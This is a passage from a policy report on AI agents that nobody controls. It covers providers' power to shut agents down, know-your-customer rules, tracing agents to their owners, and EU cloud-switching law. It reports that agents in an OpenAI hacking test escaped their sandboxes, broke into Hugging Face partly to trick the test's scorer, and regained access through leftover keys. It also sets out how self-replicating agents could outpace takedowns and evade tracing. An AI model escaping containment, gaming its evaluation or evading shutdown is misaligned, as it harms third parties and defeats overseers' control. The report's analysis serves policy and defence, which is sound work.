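To explore a remedy, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. They then tried to defeat it, using language models to help play both sides. Attackers bribed witnesses to declare living owners dead, and stricter identity checks made fake identities more valuable. In the last round, an agent invented a human owner and inherited itself. The thought experiment shows that a rule requiring an owner depends on reliably checking that the owner exists, though it doesn't show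 how likely any of these events are.

The accountability objection combines two problems that can occur separately, that nobody can stop an agent and that nobody can be held responsible for it. A court could hold a person liable for launching an agent even if that person can no longer stop it, much as it could for releasing a dangerous animal. Liability might deter future launches and compensate victims, but it would not stop ongoing harm. Conversely, a machine's owner can shut it down without knowing who launched the agent or why, but nobody would then answer for what the agent had done.

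The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because supporters can get most of what they want from an agent that its owner can still stop. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own server is safe from a provider's mistake, but it can still turn the agent off and be sued. The same is true of a customer who rents from a decentralised network and keeps the keys. Giving up the owner's control helps mainly when other people need protection from the owner. Freysa's players, for example, had reason to want a guarantee that its creators could not take back the prize money.

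Hu and Rong ask whether a network could resist arbitrary interference but still allow a justified stop. An agent could, for example, run until five of seven independent trustees vote to pause it. If each trustee independently had a 5% chance of wrongly voting to pause, the chance of a mistaken pause would be about 6 in a million, compared with 5% for a single trustee. That protection would shrink if all seven lived in one country, where a single government order could reach them all.

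## Could providers stop an agent that nobody controls?

The power that lets providers cut off customers by mistake also lets them stop an agent that is causing harm. Some researchers therefore value central hosting as a safeguard. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them without anyone else's agreement. If agents copy themselves across public infrastructure that no single party governs, nobody can enforce a shutdown.

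Providers have leverage over an agent that nobody controls because models are expensive to run. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and use, but every copy of an agent needs computing power that somebody has to pay for. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this expense the only thing intrinsic to AI that keeps agents from copying themselves without limit. A cloud provider can refuse each time an agent tries to rent a machine.

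### Rogue agents and self-sovereign agents

Commentators use the phrase "rogue AI" for several different things. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four. Agents have already done two of these, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. The other two, full escape and insider infiltration, are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close.

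Ball distinguishes rogue agents, which act without any human's knowledge or approval, from self-sovereign agents, which nobody can stop by unplugging a single machine. A coding agent that hacks a website from its developer's servers is rogue, but the developer can stop it by ending the program. A self-sovereign agent might translate manuals for paying clients and never break a law.

These cases pose different problems for providers. If an agent misbehaves on its owner's machines, the owner can override it but may not notice in time. If an agent has paid a dozen companies to host copies of itself, each can remove only the copies it hosts, and may not recognise them.

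### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that works without real-time human oversight, earns enough money to pay for its own operation, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent, each adding roughly one of these properties.

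| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on a human sponsor's accounts | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and cover its own costs | Shutting down its one host, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and start copies of itself on them | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
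| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt new methods when providers block the old ones | The same, against copies that adapt |

Qu and colleagues assume that an agent at the top level keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as earning a steady income, and changes only how it pursues that goal. If the developer lost interest or disappeared, the agent would carry on.

Agents have copied themselves between machines in closed tests. But according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, no frontier model could yet manage the whole process, mainly because it would struggle to pass identity checks and stay in operation.

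To reach the second level, an agent has to break even:

E[R] ≥ C_op

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue and C_op its running costs over the same period. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could do this for long, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects. In November Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so an agent's ability to do the work is now a much smaller obstacle.

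The score does not show that an agent could make a living. A freelancer also has to find clients, pass a platform's identity checks and collect payment, and an agent has to earn more than it spends on tokens. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, less than half of what the busy agent in the earlier example would spend on Fable 5.2. Ball expects competition among agents to push pay for online gig work down to subsistence level. Qu and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow trade, or only some of the time. Both they and Ball expect some agents to turn to crime if it pays better.

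Making an agent harder to stop also makes it more expensive to run. If every copy calls Fable 5.2, Anthropic can stop them all, wherever they run, once it recognises their accounts. To avoid this, the agent would need an open-weight model on rented chips. At the rent given earlier, a machine for Kimi K3 costs about $927 a day. If 35 copies shared the machine, each would have to earn only about $26 a day to cover the rent, but the machine's owner could stop all 35 by switching it off.

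### Copies against removals

Qu and colleagues state the condition for surviving takedowns as a race:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The first rate is the number of new copies that each existing copy starts per day, and the second is the share of copies that providers remove per day. If both rates stay constant, the expected number of copies after *t* days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

where N₀ is the number at the start. The table begins with 1,000 copies and uses invented rates.

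| New copies per copy per day | Removals per copy per day | Trend | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | Shrinks about 5% a day | 223 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Stays level | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | Doubles in about two weeks | 4,482 | 90,017 |

The average copy lasts about a week at a removal rate of 0.15 a day, and 20 days at a rate of 0.05. If each copy makes 0.10 new copies a day, providers can shrink the population by finding and removing the average copy in under ten days, so they don't need to catch every copy quickly.

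This result assumes, among other things, that removals keep pace with the population. Suppose instead that providers' security teams can remove at most 50 copies a day in total. A population of 400 produces 40 new copies a day, so the teams can shrink it, but a population of 600 produces 60 a day, which is more than they can remove. The tipping point is 500 copies, so the same teams could succeed or fail depending on when they started.

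The formula also treats each copy as independent, although copies may share a model provider or a source of money. Qu and colleagues describe three ways a developer could arrange the finances: each copy could keep its own earnings, all copies could share one wallet, or each could pay the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. If the copies share a wallet, the developer could leave them all without money by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first because they make money for the developer.

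Growth also cannot continue at a constant rate for long. If a thousand copies doubled in number every two weeks, there would be more than 60 billion within a year, far more than the world's chips could run. Profits would probably fall well before then because the copies would be competing for the same work.

Chance matters when there are only a few copies. If each copy makes an average of 0.10 new ones a day and providers remove 5% of copies a day, a family that starts with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, because providers may remove the first copy before it reproduces. If the family starts with ten copies, the chance is about 0.1%. Finding the first few copies therefore helps much more than finding the same number later.

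### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

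*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They broke in mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored the test.

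The models ran on OpenAI's computing infrastructure throughout. As Ball points out, somebody could have found the machines and pulled the plug. OpenAI's report gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and decide they do not need to stop it |
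| 5 July | While investigating an outage, staff discover that agents have compromised Artifactory and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt system |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
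| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a last related version of the model |

OpenAI could have shut the agents down but did not know that it needed to. By the time of the alert on 19 July, the intrusion had been over for six days, and no one at OpenAI had stopped it. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity against Hugging Face to the end of many agents' runs and to the lack of useful results.

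That alert came eleven days after the agents returned to the internet. These agents were not copying themselves, but if each had started an average of 0.10 copies a day, it would have left 1.1 copies behind by then, enough for the population to grow.

Hugging Face was in a weaker position because the model behind the attack was "still not known", according to its disclosure, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted. It could clean its own systems and replace stolen credentials, but it did not know which company to ask to stop the agents.

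Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI says that its current system for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. A new rule addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI now expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or planned fixes.

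The incident is weaker evidence about agents that companies sell to customers, because OpenAI had left out protections it normally uses. In a later experiment, OpenAI's standard instructions and harness made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. But OpenAI owned the model and could read the agents' reasoning, while a cloud provider that rents a machine to a stranger usually has much less information.

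Ending the programs did not undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. A provider that removes a self-sovereign agent would have to search for similar keys, accounts and repositories, or another copy could use them to continue the agent's work.

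### Would a ban backfire?

Ball considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. Businesses want agents that can work for long periods, manage money and adapt, and those abilities also help an agent survive on its own. Careful training may keep one company's agents under control, but nobody can impose it on every developer. Some people, including wealthy ones, have told Ball that they intend to release such agents.

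Ball thinks a total ban would make matters worse by shutting law-abiding agents out of legitimate work and pushing them towards crime, much as drug prohibition made the drug trade more harmful. Ball would instead give agents lasting identifiers, let lawful ones trade, and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes. Ball would also bar anonymous customers from renting large amounts of computing power, and make it hard for self-sovereign agents to control physical equipment or buy property.

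Even if some self-sovereign agents are inevitable, there may not be many. Qu and colleagues also believe that providers and governments cannot rule them out, but they write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence." In the arithmetic above, the difference in prevalence is between 11 copies and 90,000. Ball accepts that such agents may remain rare if working alone turns out to be unprofitable.

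The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. People kept buying drugs after prohibition, so dealers could still make money. A banned agent would lose lawful customers and find it harder to rent machines, and both would slow its copying. It might make up the loss through crime, especially if it could break into computers instead of paying for them. Whether a ban backfires depends on which effect is larger, and no one has measured either. Allowing lawful agents is risky too, because they can use honest income to pay for new copies. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent with a harmless goal may drift into illegal work if that brings in more money.

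People who favour prevention want to act before an agent reaches the third level. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how programs rent machines, and adding costs or human checks to services that an agent could otherwise use automatically. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations cap their agents' numbers and total spending, and avoid giving them models capable of surviving alone. A cap of 20 machines on an account, for example, would stop an agent from expanding further there, even if nobody noticed it copying itself. Such a cap does little against someone who deliberately releases an agent and opens many accounts.

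Other critics object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful way of treating software as human. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word lets companies such as OpenAI avoid responsibility. Higgins adds that agents in several later incidents do not appear to have been restricted from entering outside systems. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames developers who give agents hacking tools and leave them running unsupervised for days.

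The Hugging Face case supports part of this criticism. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its internal systems, and it found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles. But OpenAI had also set up restrictions, which the agents got past by finding unknown flaws, so a lack of restrictions cannot explain what happened. Blaming the developer is also less useful when there is no developer to blame. Victims of a self-sovereign agent could sue whoever launched it, if they can find out who that was, but this would not show a cloud provider how to get rid of the copies.

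### Could providers act together?

To remove an agent that has copies at many companies, the providers would have to recognise the copies, agree to act, and shut them down at nearly the same time. Each provider can already suspend its own customers for security reasons under its standard terms. But Reid and colleagues find that no forum brings the operators together to coordinate a shutdown and no standards body has taken on the task. They also find it unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered a shutdown across several platforms. They point to partial models elsewhere, such as the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges and the teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks.

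Two companies can cooperate quickly once they know they have the same problem. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. While investigating, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system and an outside account that the agents had used. The companies connected their investigations that day. They had been in contact three days earlier but had not made the connection, because OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

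Companies may also keep such information to themselves. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. During that time, other providers would not have known to look for similar behaviour on their own machines.

A takedown would be easier because the cloud market is concentrated. The three hyperscalers are all American, so one government could order them to act, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic over Fable 5. But an agent that expected this could rent from smaller companies, from providers in countries that would not cooperate, or from decentralised networks. A provider that refused to take part might gain customers.

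A small gap in coverage would let the agent recover. Suppose cooperating providers remove 90% of its copies in a day, and the rest are on machines in a country that does nothing. If each remaining copy starts an average of 0.10 new ones a day and nobody removes any, the agent would return to its original number of copies in about 23 days. If providers removed 99%, recovery would take about 46 days. A single joint operation therefore cannot replace steady removals, although it could give investigators time to trace the agent's money or find its developer.

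Police have faced a similar problem with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, one of the largest botnets, and later used that control to remove its software from infected machines. This gave potential victims several months of relief, but Emotet's human operators had rebuilt it by November. A self-sovereign agent would have to do the rebuilding itself. It would also need to pay for powerful chips or steal access to them, which is harder than sending spam from a hijacked home computer.

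Providers may not need to find every machine if they can cut off something that all the copies share. Hetzscholdt argues for several independent ways to stop an agent, by withdrawing its model weights, credentials, money, computing power or network access. If an agent with copies on 40 hosts depended on one company to host its model or process its payments, that company could stop all 40 without help from any cloud provider, at least until the agent found a replacement.

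Mistakes would also do more harm if providers acted together. When one provider wrongly suspends a customer, the customer can usually go to another. If all of them act on a shared list, an innocent business could lose every host at once. If providers shared flags from a detector like the one described earlier before a person had reviewed them, they could shut out more innocent customers than abusers. Each provider could also reasonably tell those customers that the accusation came from someone else.

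## Should providers have to check who rents computing power and what agents do with it?

A provider has to know which account runs a harmful agent to stop it, and who is behind that account to hold anyone responsible. Providers collect some of this information for billing, and they voluntarily review how some customers use their services. Governments and researchers have proposed making such checks compulsory. The most common proposal is a know-your-customer check, in which a seller verifies a customer's identity before selling to them, as banks must. Most of these proposals began as ways to watch companies that train very large models, and they fit agents less well.

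### Four roles for cloud providers

Governments already use private companies to enforce public rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks look for signs of money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud providers should do similar work for AI. It proposed that the duties also cover companies that train models in their own data centres, so that no company could avoid them by calling the work internal. The duties would not cover selling access to ready-made models.

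| Role | What the cloud provider would do | How feasible Heim and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and sabotage | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keep data on who uses how much computing power, and share it when the law requires | Highly feasible, because cloud providers already collect most of it |
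| Verifier | Check customers' identities, what kind of job they run and how much computing it uses | Likely feasible for large customers, but checking the exact code or data would mean looking at it |
| Enforcer | Limit or end service to customers who break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for a particular model without seeing code or data |

If the victim of an attack knows which internet address it came from, the cloud provider could use the records to look up who was renting the machine at that address.

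Preventing an incident is harder. A cloud provider can often tell from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

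This kind of classification can establish that a customer is running a model, but a shop's chatbot and an agent breaking into a hospital's computers may produce much the same power and traffic readings. Heim and colleagues suggest that an enforcer could disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but they found that a cloud provider can't currently detect such a system without seeing the customer's code or data. The provider would usually have to wait for a complaint and then act against the whole account.

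### Rules in the United States

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. The reporting duty came from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before Commerce issued a final rule.

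Since then, US policy has concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The law has treated the two differently because the Commerce Department did not consider cloud services to be exports.

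The Remote Access Security Act would change that by extending export controls to remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Commerce could use this power only where an item's use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not yet voted on its version at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

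On 19 November 2026, without waiting for the bill, Commerce brought in a rule on data centres outside the United States, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule restricts what the owner of a chip may do with it, so Commerce did not have to treat the rental itself as an export.

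The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with), or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. To comply, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, which amounts to a know-your-customer check.

A January 2026 rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicitly makes such checks a condition of some chip exports to China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of these exports, which Commerce had previously presumed it would refuse. The recipient must screen its own customers rigorously to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

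The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate that these supply about 13% of China's remote access to American chips, most of it to ByteDance, TikTok's creator. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would deal with cloud providers more directly, but it would only allow them to report suspected misuse to Commerce, not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

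These measures mostly concern who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. The November rule could apply to a Chinese bank running a harmless bookkeeping agent if the bank rented enough chips, but it would not apply to an American company running a fraudulent agent.

### Duties to report or stop harmful use

Some laws do require providers to respond to harm. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges hosting companies, including cloud providers, to tell the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one committed by an agent. But it forbids governments to impose a general duty on these companies to monitor what customers store or to search for illegal activity.

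The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A California law signed in September 2025 places a similar duty on large AI developers, covering events such as injuries or deaths caused by a loss of control over a model. Neither law requires such reports from a cloud provider that rents chips to someone running a downloaded model.

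China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to a duty to stop harmful agents. A company that offers generative AI to the public must act if it discovers that a user is breaking the law with the service. It can warn the user or restrict or suspend the account, and it must keep records and report the case to the authorities. This duty too applies only to what the company discovers, and the rules do little to help the company recognise an agent.

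### Why training thresholds miss agents

Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model on that scale would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. Few customers could pay for this, so a threshold this high exempts almost everyone.

Running an agent takes far less. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so an agent's yearly total is about

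2 × active parameters × tokens a day × 365

For an agent that processes 10 million tokens a day with a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time, this is

2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ × 365 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations a year

The estimate leaves out some extra work that long conversations require, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

| Agents running for a year | Operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
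|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.4% |
| 90,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| 270,000 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 99% |

If all 90,000 copies from the fastest-growing population in the earlier example ran for a year under one account, they would reach only a third of the threshold. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would together have reached 0.002% of it in three days if each had worked at the rate assumed here.

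The November rule's threshold is lower, but it would still miss most agents even if the rule applied to every customer. About 14,000 of these agents could run on 760 H100s at the efficiency that Heim and colleagues assume for training.

Regulators could lower a threshold until it covered a single agent, but it would then also cover anyone who used one H100 for about 20 days. That would include university students and small businesses, most of whom run no agents.

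Any fixed training threshold also soon becomes outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a capable model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly, using tests of what new models can do. This would keep the threshold useful for deciding which developers to supervise, and the safeguards a developer builds into a hosted model protect against misuse by every agent that uses it. But the threshold would not show which customer is running a harmful agent.

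Heim and colleagues suggested other triggers for models in use, including how widely a company deploys a model, how freely the model can reach the outside world, and how much it does without supervision. These describe agents much better than a count of operations does, but a cloud provider can observe only some of them. For example, it can see that a machine contacts thousands of websites, but it usually can't see whether a person approves each step.

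### Lasting identifiers for agents

A rule could require agents to identify themselves, so that no one has to infer what they are from their computing use. In Hyperdimensional, Ball compares a lasting identifier for an agent to a Social Security number, which Americans receive as children and keep for life. When an agent orders a product or contacts a business, everyone in the transaction should be able to see that it belongs to a particular person. For this to work, people would need unique identifiers too. Agents without a human owner would have their own identifiers, which businesses could block.

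Ball considers assigning an identifier either to each running agent or to the model behind it. A banned agent with its own identifier might start a new copy of itself and apply for a new number. If the identifier belonged to the model, a ban could reach every self-sovereign agent built on that model, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball thinks this shared penalty might give AI systems that help design their successors a reason to make those successors better behaved, but concedes that one crime would probably be too low a threshold for such a ban.

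A criminal agent could avoid showing its identifier by pretending to be a person, so the system would work only where businesses required an identifier from every customer, human or not, before doing something risky. A cloud provider could require one before renting out a large machine. A website that lets anyone read its pages probably couldn't, unless it was willing to turn away human readers who had no identifier. False owners, like the one in Hu and Fangting's thought experiment, are another problem.

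Nobody has built such a system. Ball doubts the US government could build one alone, partly because many Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and suggests a start-up or non-profit might have to take the lead.

### Tracing an agent through its model provider

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) presents a way to find an agent's owner without the agent's cooperation. It relies on most capable agents sending what they read to a hosted model. A victim can see only what the agent does, and the model provider can't tell which of the many sessions on its customers' accounts is causing the harm.

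Their method connects the two with a marker they call a canary. Suppose an agent is messaging people to trick them out of their savings, and the police take over one victim's side of the conversation.

1. The police put a marker in a reply, such as a made-up order number.
2. They note when the agent receives the reply.
3. They ask model providers to search the sessions that were active around that time.
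4. A provider that finds the marker identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the details to the police through the usual legal process.

An exact code works well if the owner isn't trying to hide. In the conversation and hacking tests, the search recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes never reach the model, because an agent may summarise a web page before the model reads it.

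An owner who expects to be traced could have all incoming text reworded, which would destroy a code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use traits of the text, such as its tone or subject. Any one trait appears in many conversations, so the police would secretly choose a combination. There are 142,506 ways to choose five traits from a list of 30. The provider would then look for sessions that contain most of the chosen five.

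Chocron and colleagues tested this on computer-generated conversations, on real web pages, and on a hacking agent working through 15 practice challenges.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

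Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 100,000 conversations are active when the police make their request, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 innocent matches alongside the guilty one. A stricter test, which required six traits out of nine, lowered the error rate to 0.2%, but that would still produce about 200 innocent matches, and the test missed a fifth of the marked conversations.

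Repeating the test would help. If the police marked the same agent twice with different traits, and the errors were independent, the number of innocent accounts that matched both times would be about

100,000 × 0.015² ≈ 23

Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list and say that people should review it before anyone takes action.

General rewording to evade detection reduced the share of marked conversations found to 83% and made little difference for web pages. An owner who knew the full list of possible traits could reduce the share for conversations to 19%. In separate tests of the hacking agent, evasion reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

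The evidence has other weaknesses. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The method can't trace an agent that runs its own copy of a model, and it needs an honest provider that keeps logs. Someone also has to predict where the agent will read next, which is easy in a conversation but hard if the agent is moving between strangers' servers.

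Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show why tracing matters. Their tracing method might have helped, but only if Hugging Face had placed a marker while the agents were still active and OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. A tracing duty would need to cover in-house use explicitly, as Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers.

Tracing also leads only to an account. If the account holder gave a false name, the provider can close the account, but the police may have nobody to question. Identity checks would make tracing more useful, though neither measure would expose a thief who uses someone else's account. In the earlier case of the stolen AWS keys, a trace would have led to the agency that owned them.

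### Privacy

Heim and colleagues answer privacy concerns mainly by arguing that their scheme would affect only companies whose projects cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Cloud providers could check those customers using information they mostly already have, and report to the government only when they suspected a violation. This argument doesn't apply to agents, because individuals can afford to run them. A US government advisory committee criticized the 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer, both on privacy grounds and because it doubted the proposal would be effective against cyberattacks.

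Governments could also misuse the information. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services.

Tracing exposes less data than routine reporting would, because the provider searches its own logs and shows the police only the matches. But the search can't distinguish an agent from a person who pastes text into a chatbot. A government could send marked messages to an anonymous critic and identify the critic's account if the critic asked a chatbot to translate them. Chocron and colleagues would restrict requests to authorised bodies and keep records for later audits, but these safeguards protect people only where someone independent can refuse a request.

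Ball's ban on renting large amounts of computing power anonymously would still allow anonymous speech. Cloud providers could apply this distinction, because publishing a blog doesn't take a server full of AI chips. Model providers would find it harder, since people use the same accounts to write and to run agents.

### Small clouds and customers who leave

The cost of a check matters most when the sale is small. If verifying a customer costs $10, a provider renting out a server for $5 to $10 a month spends at least a month's revenue on the check. For the $27,800-a-month machine that can run Kimi K3, the same check costs less than 0.04% of the first month's revenue.

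An agent that uses a powerful model needs either an account with a model provider or expensive chips. A rule could therefore exempt small servers and check customers only at those two points. This would cover most agents that use powerful models, and small hosting companies would be unaffected unless they rent out such chips. It would miss agents that run small models on their owners' computers.

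Some customers would move to avoid the checks. Chinese companies already rent most of their American chips outside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank cited by Rogelberg, thinks this is probably because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on chips at home. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the estimate of China's remote access, expects smuggling to shift towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe because the November rule limits chip sales to Southeast Asia.

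Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips. That penalty would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips, and it could hurt American chip companies.

Checks are harder to impose on decentralised networks because no single company takes the orders. A government could still require the owners of large machines to check their customers, since the biggest models need data-centre hardware wherever they run. An agent could look for an owner in a country without such a law, but it would have fewer machines to choose from and might pay more. The checks would therefore not stop every agent, but the added expense could stop one that barely covers its costs.

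### More power for the largest companies

Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would involve so few companies. But they acknowledged a conflict of interest when a cloud provider also develops AI or has invested in a developer. Such a provider has a reason to overlook a partner's violations, and it could learn about a competitor's work while checking it. They suggested outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for the cloud providers themselves.

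Compulsory checks could also make providers too cautious. Suppose a provider faces a $10 million fine for hosting a dangerous agent, and one in 10,000 customers of a certain kind runs one. The expected fine is $1,000 per customer. If each of these customers brings in $600 a year, the provider would do better to refuse them all, even though nearly all are harmless. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms for similar reasons.

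The law can reduce this effect by fining providers for skipping a required check, not for every dangerous agent that gets past one. A provider that did the checks could then keep unusual customers without risking a fine. Heim and colleagues also recommend giving customers a way to appeal and correct problems.

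## What limits on providers' own power have been proposed?

Regulators and researchers have proposed several limits on providers' power, including the right of appeal that Heim and colleagues recommend. Other proposals would make it cheaper to leave a provider, require providers to treat outside agents as well as they treat their own, or give people publicly funded computing to use instead. The European Union has turned more of these ideas into law than the United States or the United Kingdom, but its rules mostly cover cloud providers. Companies that sell access to models have far fewer such duties.

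### The EU's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider. Penningtons' *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that providers must remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to switching. DLA Piper (2025) says a customer can end a contract with at most two months' notice, even after agreeing to a longer term. The move should normally take up to 30 days, or up to seven months in exceptional cases, according to Deloitte Legal. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data, according to the text of the Act published by Hannes Snellman.

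An owner who uses all of these periods would finish leaving in about four months, or about ten if the provider needs the full extension. The provider has to keep the service running during the move, so the owner can test an agent on the new cloud before switching off the old copy. These protections don't help much in a sudden suspension, when the agent has already stopped.

Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge customers for switching, but only what the switch costs the provider. After that they can charge nothing, even when customers move to their own machines (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Customers still pay ordinary service fees, their own migration costs and charges for moving data between two clouds used side by side.

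Providers can also charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, if they disclosed it before the customer signed. Suppose a firm has 100 terabytes to move and $1 million left on a spending commitment, and the penalty is 20% of the remaining commitment. The ban on switching charges saves the firm about $7,800 at the prices given earlier, but the penalty costs it $200,000.

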